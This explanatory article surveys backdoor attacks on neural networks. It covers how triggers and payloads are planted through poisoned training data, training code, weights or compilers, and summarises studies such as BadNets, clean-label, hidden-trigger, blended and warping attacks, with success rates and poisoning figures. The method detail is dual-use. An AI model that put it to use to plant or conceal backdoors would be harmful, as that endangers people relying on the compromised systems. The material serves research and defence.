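# Backdoor attacks on neural networks: how they are planted, and how they could target groups and individuals

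## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants while the network is being made. The network works normally unless an input has a property the attacker chose, in which case it produces the output the attacker wanted. A common example is a camera system that reads road signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a yellow sticky note on it. The property that activates the backdoor (here, the note) is the *trigger*, and the network's response is the *payload*. Many researchers call a backdoor a trojan.

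Most organisations that build neural networks rely partly on outside sources. They collect training data from the web, download networks that others have trained and run code from public repositories, and whoever supplies these could tamper with them. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to detect such tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trojans that stay inactive during normal testing and activate when the trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, a name, a voice or a face, so a backdoor can single out people as well as objects such as road signs.

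### Networks, training and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. A network that classifies pictures takes in the pixels as a list of numbers and puts out a list of probabilities, one for each class it knows ("stop sign", "speed limit" and so on). The class with the highest probability is its answer. In between lie layers of simple arithmetic. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019), in *BadNets*, layer $i$ computes

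$$a_i = \phi(w_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are this layer's settings, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. People usually call all these settings the network's *weights*, though strictly the $b_i$ are "biases". The number of layers, their sizes and their connections make up the *architecture*, which a designer chooses in advance.

The weights come from training. The developer collects many examples, each with its correct answer, or label. A *loss function* compares the network's answer with the label and returns a single number, which is large when the answer is badly wrong. The training program computes this loss on a batch of examples, works out which way to shift each weight to reduce it, shifts them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch. Training can produce weights that recognise a stop sign without anyone writing rules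 for doing so. There are often millions of these weights, and an engineer can tell very little from reading them about what the network has learned.

A network can do well on its training examples merely by memorising them, so developers measure its accuracy on a held-out test set of examples not used in training (Gu and colleagues call this the validation set). In the arrangement they analyse, a customer pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it only if its accuracy on the customer's own held-out examples reaches a target, so a backdoored network must also reach that target to be accepted.

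### Two tasks in one model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoored model as one that performs two tasks and switches between them. Let $Bd(x)$ be a test that returns 1 if the input $x$ has the trigger and 0 if it does not. A backdoored model $\theta^*$ then behaves as follows:

$$\theta^*(x) = y \ \text{ if } Bd(x) = 0, \qquad \theta^*(x) = y^* \ \text{ if } Bd(x) = 1$$

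The correct answer is $y$, and $y^*$ is the answer the attacker wants. The first line is the *main task*, which the developer openly trains the model to do, and the second is the *backdoor task*. Both tasks must use the same set of possible outputs. A sign reader with three classes can only output one of those three, although an attacker may give those outputs a private meaning.

A backdoor's payload can be a different task rather than one fixed wrong answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to read two-digit numbers and gave it two backdoors, one that made it add the digits and one that made it multiply them. The model should answer 10 when shown 73 with the first trigger, and 21 when shown 73 with the second.

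Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. For example, in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) write the second line as $f(\tau(x)) = y_t$, where $\tau$ inserts the trigger into a clean input and $y_t$ is the attacker's target output. This fits a trigger that someone adds, such as a sticker, but it does not fit the attack in *You Are the Trigger*, where Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech recognition models so that the targeted person's natural voice set off the payload without anything being inserted. The predicate $Bd(x)$ covers both cases because it depends only on whether the property is present, not on who put it there.

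The type of trigger affects who could mount an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, describes backdoor attacks as needing control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. This is true for stickers and pixel patterns, but a *semantic trigger* occurs naturally in inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is finished. Such a trigger has to be rare, because the main task and the backdoor task require different outputs for the same ordinary input. A backdoor that activated on half of all inputs would ruin the main task.

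### Measuring an attack

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses 20,000 photographs to train a model to read road signs. An attacker has already altered 200 of them, all of stop signs, by pasting a yellow square on each and changing its label to "speed limit". These 200 are *poisoned examples*, and the *poisoning rate* is 200 out of 20,000, or 1%. A researcher then tests the trained model alongside a clean model trained on the original photographs.

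| Test | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on 2,000 ordinary photographs | 1,900 (95.0%) | 1,894 (94.7%) |
| "Speed limit" on 300 new stop signs with the yellow square | 3 (1%) | 291 (97%) |

The first row gives the *clean accuracy*, how often a model is right on inputs without the trigger. The second gives the *attack success rate*, how often an input with the trigger produces the payload. An attacker wants both to be high, and the developer normally sees only the clean accuracy.

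Papers define the poisoning rate in slightly different ways. *CatBack* (2025) divides the number of added poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, while Corallo and colleagues divide it by the size of the whole training set. Adding 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones gives 1% by the first definition and 0.99% by the second, so the difference matters only when the attacker supplies a large share of the data.

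Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and trained it to answer "hen" whenever one particular pixel was altered. Clean accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%, while the attack success rate rose from 0% to 99%. It is worth comparing an attack's success rate with the rate before the attack, which can already be high. When they trained another model to rate every film review containing a certain name as positive, the success rate was 98%, but the model without the backdoor already rated 53% of such reviews positive, since it had only two answers to choose from.

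With a semantic trigger, the false-positive rate also matters. This is how often the payload appears when the trigger is absent. On the speech recogniser Parakeet, Krčo and colleagues report 97.0% success on the target's voice and no false positives on other speakers. On Whisper-medium, the figures were 90.2% and 1.7%. The backdoor also raised Whisper-medium's word error rate on one public benchmark from 6.69% to 13.24%. A careful buyer might well notice that increase, so some attackers will fail to keep their backdoors hidden.

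### Why ordinary testing misses it

A held-out test set consists of ordinary inputs, which lack the trigger. If a share $q$ of the test examples does contain it, the payload can lower the measured accuracy by at most $q$. Suppose that 2 of the 2,000 test photographs above had a yellow square on them by accident. The backdoor would lower the measured accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and the developer would see two extra mistakes in a total of about a hundred. The film-review model's trigger was a name that does occur in real text, but the model's clean accuracy stayed at 91% because only a few of the test reviews mentioned that name.

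Testing on more of the same data hardly helps to find a backdoor, and neither does guessing the trigger. There are about 840 billion ways to change a single pixel in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Attackers can make triggers much harder to guess than that. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) presents an image trigger with 300 bits of entropy, so a defender who knew its general style would still have to get 300 yes-or-no guesses right. Its text trigger has only 22 bits, yet it does not occur once in the whole of Wikipedia. The paper compares such triggers to passwords, and the comparison fits because anyone who knows the trigger can expose the backdoor with a single input. Defenders have better methods than guessing, but those methods also have limits.

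### What people confuse it with

Backdoors are most closely related to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small, carefully computed changes that make a model misclassify them. Adversarial examples work on models that nobody has tampered with, and Gu and colleagues call them bugs in non-malicious models. Some adversarial patterns are universal, meaning that the same patch produces the same wrong answer when pasted onto almost any picture. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, contrary to much of the literature, that a backdoor with a pixel pattern has exactly this effect but requires more of the attacker, who must alter the model as well as the input.

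Attackers use backdoors chiefly because they can choose the trigger, whereas with adversarial examples they have to discover one. The trigger can be a single pixel or something already in the scene. The behavior it causes can also be far more complex. Adversarial examples can make a model perform a different task, but according to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the altered area then covers almost 90% of the image.

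Read literally, their two-line definition also fits a model nobody has tampered with, if $Bd(x)$ means "the picture contains an adversarial patch". The formula describes the model's behaviour but not how that behaviour arose. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans without an attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, and that an attacker can potentially exploit these. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) presents a "backdoor attack" that changes neither the training data nor the weights. Neither is a backdoor in the strict sense, since nobody planted anything in the model, though the harm to the victim may be the same.

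Poisoning that only makes a model worse is a different attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, until the filter began to block legitimate mail. This damage usually shows up in the standard accuracy figures. The TrojAI documentation distinguishes trojans by their specificity, since a trojaned model remains useful and fails only when the trigger is present. Targeted poisoning, another type of attack, changes the answer for a few inputs selected in advance. It has no trigger that the attacker could add to a new input.

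Software backdoors are much older than those in neural networks. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that translates human-readable code into machine code, can insert a backdoor into another program whose source code is clean. A software backdoor is a set of instructions, and someone inspecting the machine code can in principle find the branch that lets the intruder in. Gu and colleagues explain why a network is harder to inspect. An attacker would ideally add a second, small network to detect the trigger and override the answer. But the customer usually specifies the architecture, so the detector has to be built into the same weights that perform the network's normal task.

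Geigel (2013) trained a network with a compromised dataset and modified code, encoding a malicious payload in the weights alongside the data for the network's intended task. One specific input made the system interpret the encoded data as a payload, and Geigel tested the method with an existing piece of binary code. Krčo and colleagues credit this work with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network. It is better seen as a precursor to later attacks, because the network served mainly to hide conventional malware, whereas the payload in later attacks is the model's own wrong answer.

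### Where an attacker can get in

Making a model takes many steps, and researchers have shown attacks at most of them.

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some examples, often with their labels | A source from which the developer gets data |
| Training code | The calculation of the loss | Code that the developer runs during training |
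| Order of the data | The sequence in which examples reach the model | The sampler, the routine that picks the next examples |
| Weights | The numbers themselves | The training run, or the model file before its user loads it |
| Architecture | The layers and their connections | The design of the model |
| Compiler | The translation of the finished model into machine code | The compiler, or its part for one kind of hardware |

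The access and knowledge an attacker needs depend on the method. The data supplier in Corallo and colleagues' study cannot influence the training and does not know what kind of model the victim will use. If the supplier must also leave every label correct, the attack is called *clean-label* and is harder. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker changes only the loss calculation and never sees the data, the training run or the resulting model. An attacker who infects the sampler does not alter any examples. Tampering with the weights takes more access but avoids every check on the training data, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) compares the compiler attack to Thompson's, because the compiler adds connections or conditions that the developer never wrote.

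Clifford and colleagues also describe attacks on the compiled program and on the weights in memory while the model is running. *(A)iSpy* (2026) combines two routes. One attacker submits poisoned examples, and compromised middleware in the training system recognises them and amplifies their effect. Inspecting one step does not catch tampering at a later one, so a developer who has checked every photograph can still get a backdoor from the compiler.

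Poisoning the training data is still the most studied way to plant a backdoor in computer vision models. The attacker needs little access, and Gu and colleagues mainly used this method when they began the modern line of work in 2017.

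## BadNets: poisoning the training data with a visible mark

Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many users pay someone else to do it. Gu and colleagues designed their attack for this arrangement, in which the user specifies the architecture and the trainer returns the finished weights. The trainer can do almost anything to produce them, such as adding examples, changing the training settings or writing in weights by hand, but must keep to the architecture and never sees the user's held-out examples.

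To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks some of the training examples at random and copies them. The trainer adds a small mark, such as a yellow square, to each copy and gives it the label that the attacker wants marked inputs to receive. The trainer then adds the copies to the original data, trains the network on all of it, and sends the network to the user for the accuracy check.

Because the originals stay in the data, the network trains on the same stop sign twice, once without the square and labeled "stop", and once with the square and labeled "speed limit". The two pictures differ only in the square, so the network can match both labels only if its answer depends on the square. An attacker can also mark some of the originals instead of copies, since the network still learns the normal answer from the unmarked stop signs.

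### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two ordinary layers. Trained on clean data, it classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in every original image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

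In the simplest version, the attacker wants the network to read one digit as another, such as a marked 7 as a 2. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel mark. The least successful attack, making the network read a marked 1 as a 5, failed on only 0.09% of marked images. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some pairs it fell slightly.

The "all-to-all" attack makes the network classify every marked digit as the next digit up. This is harder because the mark alone doesn't determine the answer. The network has to recognise a marked 3 as a 3 to answer 4. The attack failed on 0.56% of marked images. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

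As the share of marked images in the training data grew, the backdoor failed less often but the network misread more clean digits. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the data. In some of these attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size (how far each update moves the weights) or the batch size to get training to converge. A dishonest trainer can change these settings, but someone who only supplies data cannot.

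### Road signs

Gu and colleagues next ran a more realistic experiment, using 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a detector that finds the signs in a scene and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They pasted the triggers in digitally and scaled them to the sign, but could not tilt them to match its angle.

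| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues consider the average accuracies comparable and conclude that all three backdoored networks would pass the user's test. That is reasonable if the user checks only the average. But the bomb network's accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, so a user who checked each class separately would have good reason to reject it.

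BadNets also trained networks to give a random wrong answer whenever the mark appeared. With the yellow square as the mark, accuracy on marked signs fell to 1.3%. The square also lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the backdoor doesn't account for a small part of the drop.

To try the attack on a real sign, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure that no cars were around and removed the note afterwards.)

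This was a single photograph, and later measurements suggest that such attacks are less dependable. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that triggers with a fixed pattern are unreliable in the physical world, and that their success rate drops sharply as the camera's angle and distance change. Training on many slightly different versions of the trigger helped, and a real basketball could then set off the backdoor. Other researchers have used traffic cones and footballs, according to *FIGhost* (2025), which notes that such objects affect every system that has them in view, so the attacker has little control over when the attack happens.

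### Retraining for Swedish signs

Many users download a trained network and *fine-tune* it, training it further on their own data. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could survive fine-tuning. In their scenario, the victim downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes instead of three. The victim keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures.

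The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of marked ones, a drop of 13.3 points. A network adapted in the same way from the backdoor-free US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%, a drop of 2.5 points. The backdoor therefore survived in a weakened form. The new network still classified most marked signs correctly, and the attacker could not directly choose the wrong answer for the others because the victim had retrained the layers that assign the classes.

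The paper's abstract reports a larger average drop in accuracy, 25% when the trigger is present, but this required an extra step. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons (individual units of a layer) in the last convolutional layer of the US network that were active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by a factor $k$ and then adapted the network to Swedish signs as before.

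| Network | Clean Swedish signs | Marked Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, $k=1$ (no amplification) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, $k=10$ | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, $k=20$ | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, $k=50$ | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Backdoored, $k=100$ | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The abstract's figure matches the row for $k=20$, where the backdoored network classifies 45.1% of marked signs correctly and the network without a backdoor 70.2%. This amplified network is 23.2 points less accurate on marked signs than on clean ones. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but in their table the amplified network is 4.4 points less accurate on clean signs than the network without a backdoor.

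BadNets also examined how a backdoored network might reach its victims. The most popular source of trained networks at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, which listed 39 models on a wiki that an attacker could edit. Twenty-two of the linked model pages gave no hash, a digital fingerprint that lets users check that they have the file the model's author posted. Another model had a hash that did not match its file, probably because the author had forgotten to update it, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

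### An attacker who can only add pictures

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave their attacker much less power. This attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, hasn't seen the training data and can only add a few pictures to it, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The attacker targets a face recognition system, such as one that unlocks doors for staff, and wants to pass for a colleague with access to more rooms.

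Chen and colleagues trained a nine-layer face recogniser on about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. Without poisoning, it identified 97.83% of test pictures correctly. The attack that needed the fewest poisoned pictures used a single photograph as the trigger. The attacker added five copies of it to the training data, each with slight random noise and labelled with the target person's name. In all ten trials, the network identified both the photograph and 20 new noisy versions of it as the target person. However, this kind of backdoor responds only to close copies of one picture.

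If the trigger is an accessory, anyone can use the backdoor by wearing it. Chen and colleagues pasted an image of a pair of glasses onto various people's faces and labelled the pictures with the target person's name. With medium-sized glasses, 57 such pictures were enough for the attack to succeed around 90% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%. Other glasses never set off the backdoor.

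Fifty-seven pictures are only about 0.01% of the training set, but they may be a substantial part of what the network learns about the colleague. The dataset averages about 470 pictures per person, so the poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of a typical person's total.

Some accessories work much better than others. In one variant, Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training pictures so that a human checker would probably miss them. Fifty-seven pictures with medium-sized purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%, but the same number with large black-framed glasses gave only 7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

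Chen and colleagues then tested real glasses, photographing five friends from five angles in sunglasses and in reading glasses. To test each person, they poisoned the training data with photographs of the other four and some digitally edited faces. The sunglasses worked in every photograph of two people after 40 poisoned examples, but for the other three they still failed at some angles after 200. Reading glasses worked less well, although after 80 examples they succeeded in at least one of the five photographs of each person, which could be enough for an intruder who can try repeatedly.

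Simple defences did little. Counting the pictures of each person did not expose the attack, because the counts already varied so much that a few dozen extra did not stand out. Chen and colleagues also deleted the 5% of pictures that differed most from the average, but this removed none of the poisoned ones. Starting from a network that someone else had trained on clean faces raised the number of poisoned examples needed about tenfold for some attacks, but not at all for others.

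### Why networks learn the rule so readily

In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues could see the backdoor in the weights, because some filters in the first layer appeared to do nothing but detect the trigger. They found no such filters in the first layer of the road-sign networks. They think this is partly because signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its detector over several layers. By the last convolutional layer, the detector was visible as the three groups of neurons that they later amplified.

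A network must have room for this extra detector. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain where the room comes from, beginning with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$ of the pixels and answers according to its sign. Suppose that ordinary images contain nothing in some direction $\eta$, just as MNIST digits are always dark in the bottom right corner. Adding a multiple $c\,\eta$ to the weights then makes no difference to an ordinary image $x$, because $\langle \eta, x\rangle = 0$. For a marked image $x+\eta$, if $w$ itself has no part along $\eta$, the sum becomes

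$$\langle w + c\,\eta,\; x+\eta\rangle = \langle w, x\rangle + c\,\lVert\eta\rVert^2$$

If $c$ is large enough, the mark outweighs everything else in the picture. The clean examples don't constrain $c$, so the poisoned ones can determine it. Manoj and Blum also show that when images have far more dimensions than the data use, even a random pattern will probably work as a trigger.

They call the general form of this spare room *memorization capacity*, the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. Some learning problems have no such capacity, so a backdoor attack on them cannot succeed. In other cases, training can expose the attack. If the trigger is smaller than the gap between the classes, and the training method requires that gap to be kept, no linear classifier can fit enough poisoned examples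 along with the clean ones.

A network with room for the rule still has to learn it during training. This is often easy, because a yellow square looks much the same every time and always comes with the same label, whereas real stop signs vary. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine attacks and found that the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) attributes this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest features that predict the label. Its method adds a shallow side branch to a deep network. The branch learns the trigger first, so there is little pressure on the deep part to learn it.

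BadNets is a partial exception. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that with this attack the loss on poisoned examples sometimes falls more slowly than on clean ones, which suggests that the network takes longer to learn the trigger than the main task. The network still ends up with a strong backdoor.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a backdoor is the same kind of feature as the others a network learns. In poisoned data, an octagonal shape predicts "stop" and a yellow square predicts "speed limit", and nothing in the data shows that only one of these is legitimate. They prove that backdoors cannot, in general, be distinguished from other features without some assumption about the structure of the data. They assume in their own detection method that the backdoor is the strongest feature present.

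### Does learning features make a network easier to backdoor?

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proposes a more specific explanation. Simpler methods compute fixed features of the input and learn only how much weight to give each one. Seddik and Seddik argue that neural networks are more vulnerable because they also learn the features themselves.

They study a model small enough to solve exactly, a single neuron that computes

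$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

and answers according to the sign of $f$. Without the squared term, this is a linear classifier. The squared term is the learned feature, and it responds to how far the input extends in the direction $u$. The data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to those examples and flips their labels. Seddik and Seddik then calculate how strong the trigger must be to reach a given success rate as $\pi$ shrinks.

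In the linear model, the poison shifts the weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. The trigger moves an input a distance $\alpha$ in the same direction, so its effect on the answer is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep this effect constant, $\alpha$ must scale as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If the model also has a feature aligned with the trigger, training makes $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. Squaring the trigger's displacement contributes another $\alpha^2$, so the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$ and $\alpha$ only has to scale as $\pi^{-1/4}$. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model with the learned feature. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case.

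Seddik and Seddik tested these exponents on synthetic data and three image collections, and the results came close to the predictions. For the image collections, they trained the neuron on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as the images, rather than on the images themselves. They also aligned $u$ with the trigger in advance. This simplification seems reasonable, because $u$ still pointed largely towards the trigger when they let training choose it in a separate check. They also trained a full network with its features either frozen or free to change, and a weaker trigger was enough at every poisoning level when the features could change.

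Their most striking comparison is harder to interpret. On the MNIST-based data, with $\pi$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the model with the learned feature and 15% of the time on the model without it. But the model with the feature was also better at the main task, with 97% clean accuracy against 85%. On the synthetic data, where both models had 93% clean accuracy, the attack succeeded 8% of the time on each at the same settings. The success rates differed only with stronger triggers. At $\alpha = 5$, they were 70% with the feature and 33% without it.

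Feature learning is not necessary to explain why stickers like those in BadNets work. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of MNIST digits and small pictures of clothing. They then trained two linear classifiers and a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. None of these learns features the way a neural network does, yet the attack succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time at poisoning rates of 5% to 20%. Feature learning would matter more to an attacker who wants a faint trigger or can add only a few examples.

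Seddik and Seddik also suggest that their result may explain the finding that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, however large the training set. Their formula does not quite imply this, because success with a fixed trigger depends on the share $\pi$ of poisoned examples, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow in proportion to the data. If the number stayed the same while the data grew tenfold, the trigger would have to be about 1.8 times as strong.

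In Manoj and Blum's analysis, the number of poisoned examples needed stays fixed even when the clean data grow without limit, because they assume a learner that fits every training example perfectly, however rare. Seddik and Seddik's neuron instead minimises the average error over all the data, so a few poisoned examples count for less as the dataset grows.

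## Triggers that are hidden, or already present in the input

A person could notice that the yellow square on a BadNets-style poisoned stop sign doesn't belong there, or that the label contradicts the picture. Later researchers found ways to remove each of these faults, and some added no mark at all. People might catch an attack when they inspect the training data, or later when they see the input that sets off the backdoor, but most hidden triggers escape only one of these checks.

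### Patterns blended into the whole picture

Chen and colleagues, who used glasses as a trigger for face recognition, also tried spreading a faint pattern over the entire image. They mixed each pixel of a picture $x$ with the matching pixel of a pattern $t$:

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,t$$

With $a = 0.2$, every pixel's colour moves a fifth of the way towards the pattern's. At this strength, a Hello Kitty cartoon is visible as a watermark, but a pattern of random coloured pixels is hard to see.

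The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data and a stronger one when carrying out the attack. Chen and colleagues blended the random pattern into 115 faces at $a = 0.2$ and added them to about 600,000 clean pictures, a poisoning rate of roughly 0.02%. The attack succeeded 53.7% of the time when they blended the pattern into new faces at the same strength, and 97.4% of the time at $a = 0.5$. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 97.8%.

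The choice of pattern mattered even more when the victim started from a network trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer. Eleven pictures with the random pattern gave a success rate of 99.9%, while the cartoon took 1,154 pictures to reach 92.7%.

Blending hides the pattern, but each of the 115 pictures is still labeled with the wrong person's name, so anyone who knows the faces could spot the mistake. The attacker also has to alter the whole image when triggering the backdoor, which is difficult in front of a real camera.

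### Correct labels

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that wrong labels are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to compute the loss on each picture in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. Mislabelled pictures tend to have a high loss. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

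In a clean-label attack, every label stays correct. The obvious method is to put the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, so an attacker who wants the answer "bird" would mark photographs of birds. This mostly failed when Turner and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Even when they marked a quarter of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The network can learn to classify the birds without the mark, so relying on the mark would barely reduce the loss.

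They therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the mark. Their more effective method borrows from adversarial examples:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ stands for the weights of a separate network that the attacker trained, and $L$ is that network's loss. The attacker searches for the change, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that makes the bird hardest to classify. Turner and colleagues allowed a total change equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a person still sees a bird.

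With 75 of these pictures, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not noticeably change. Turner and colleagues also measured the loss on the poisoned pictures with the mark removed. It stayed high throughout training, which suggests the network was classifying those pictures by the mark rather than by the bird. When they poisoned every picture in a class, the network could no longer recognise that class without the mark.

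The mark in these experiments was a black-and-white square of 3 by 3 pixels, which an inspector could still see. Turner and colleagues made it much fainter and repeated it in all four corners, because developers often flip and crop training pictures at random, which made a mark in a single corner almost useless. The fainter version needed about 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.6% of the training set. Showing the trained network the mark at full strength raised the success rate to nearly 100% for every class where the faint mark had worked more than 20% of the time.

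This method requires the attacker to train a substitute network and compute a separate change for each picture. *Checkerboard* (2026) requires neither, because its trigger is a fixed checkerboard pattern computed from a formula. It outperformed earlier clean-label attacks that also limit the size of the pixel changes. Clean-label attacks on text are harder, according to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), because the trigger has to fit into a sentence without distorting its meaning.

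### A trigger that never appears in the training data

Close inspection can still reveal the trigger in Turner and colleagues' images. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) kept the trigger out of the training data entirely.

Their attack uses the network's *features*, the numbers that its later layers compute from a picture and its last layer uses to choose a class. Two pictures can look quite different to a person and still have similar features. Suppose the attacker wants the network to mistake warplanes for French bulldogs whenever a small coloured patch is present. The attacker takes a photograph $t$ of a bulldog and a photograph $\tilde{s}$ of a warplane with the patch pasted on, and searches for a new picture $z$:

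$$\min_z \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The function $f$ returns a picture's features. Saha and colleagues mostly set $\varepsilon$ to 16, so each colour value in $z$ stays within 16 steps of its value in the bulldog photograph. The result looks like a bulldog and has the correct label, "French bulldog", but its features are close to those of the patched warplane. Training on such pictures moves the boundary between the classes so that the network classifies many patched warplanes as bulldogs. The attacker varies the warplane and the patch's position during the search so that the attack works for new photographs and any position of the patch.

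Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they added 100 poisoned pictures (about 6% of the total) to 1,600 clean ones and retrained the last layer of a network to tell the two classes apart. A patch covering less than 2% of the image reduced accuracy on the source class from 98.7% to 43.7%, a success rate of 56.3% since there were only two classes. When the same number of poisoned pictures were openly marked and mislabelled, accuracy fell to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

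The attack was less reliable with more classes. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned pictures, it succeeded 69.3% of the time when the attacker targeted a single source class, but 30.7% when the patch had to work on every class. With 1,000 classes, the success rate for a single source class was 36%.

The attacker also needs to know how the victim's network computes its features, and those features must not change much afterwards. In one test, Saha and colleagues matched the features of an earlier layer and found that the attack was weaker when the victim retrained more layers. Accuracy on patched pictures was 50.4% if the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% if the victim retrained the last three. The attack therefore works best against victims who download a well-known network and make small adjustments.

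### Warped pictures and triggers that vary

A patch may be absent from the training data, but anyone looking at the input can see it when the attacker uses it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, addressed this by bending the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it:

$$\mathcal{B}(x) = \mathcal{W}(x, M)$$

The warping field $M$ specifies, for each pixel of the warped picture, the nearby point in the original that supplies its colour. To make $M$, the attacker chooses small random shifts at the points of a 4-by-4 grid and interpolates smoothly between them. The attacker uses the same field for every picture. People are poor at noticing such small distortions, but networks detect them easily.

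Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker trains the network and delivers it to a customer. On CIFAR-10, they warped 10% of the training pictures and gave them all the same wrong label. The backdoor worked 99.55% of the time, and the network classified 94.15% of clean pictures correctly. When they displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the attack still succeeded on 96%.

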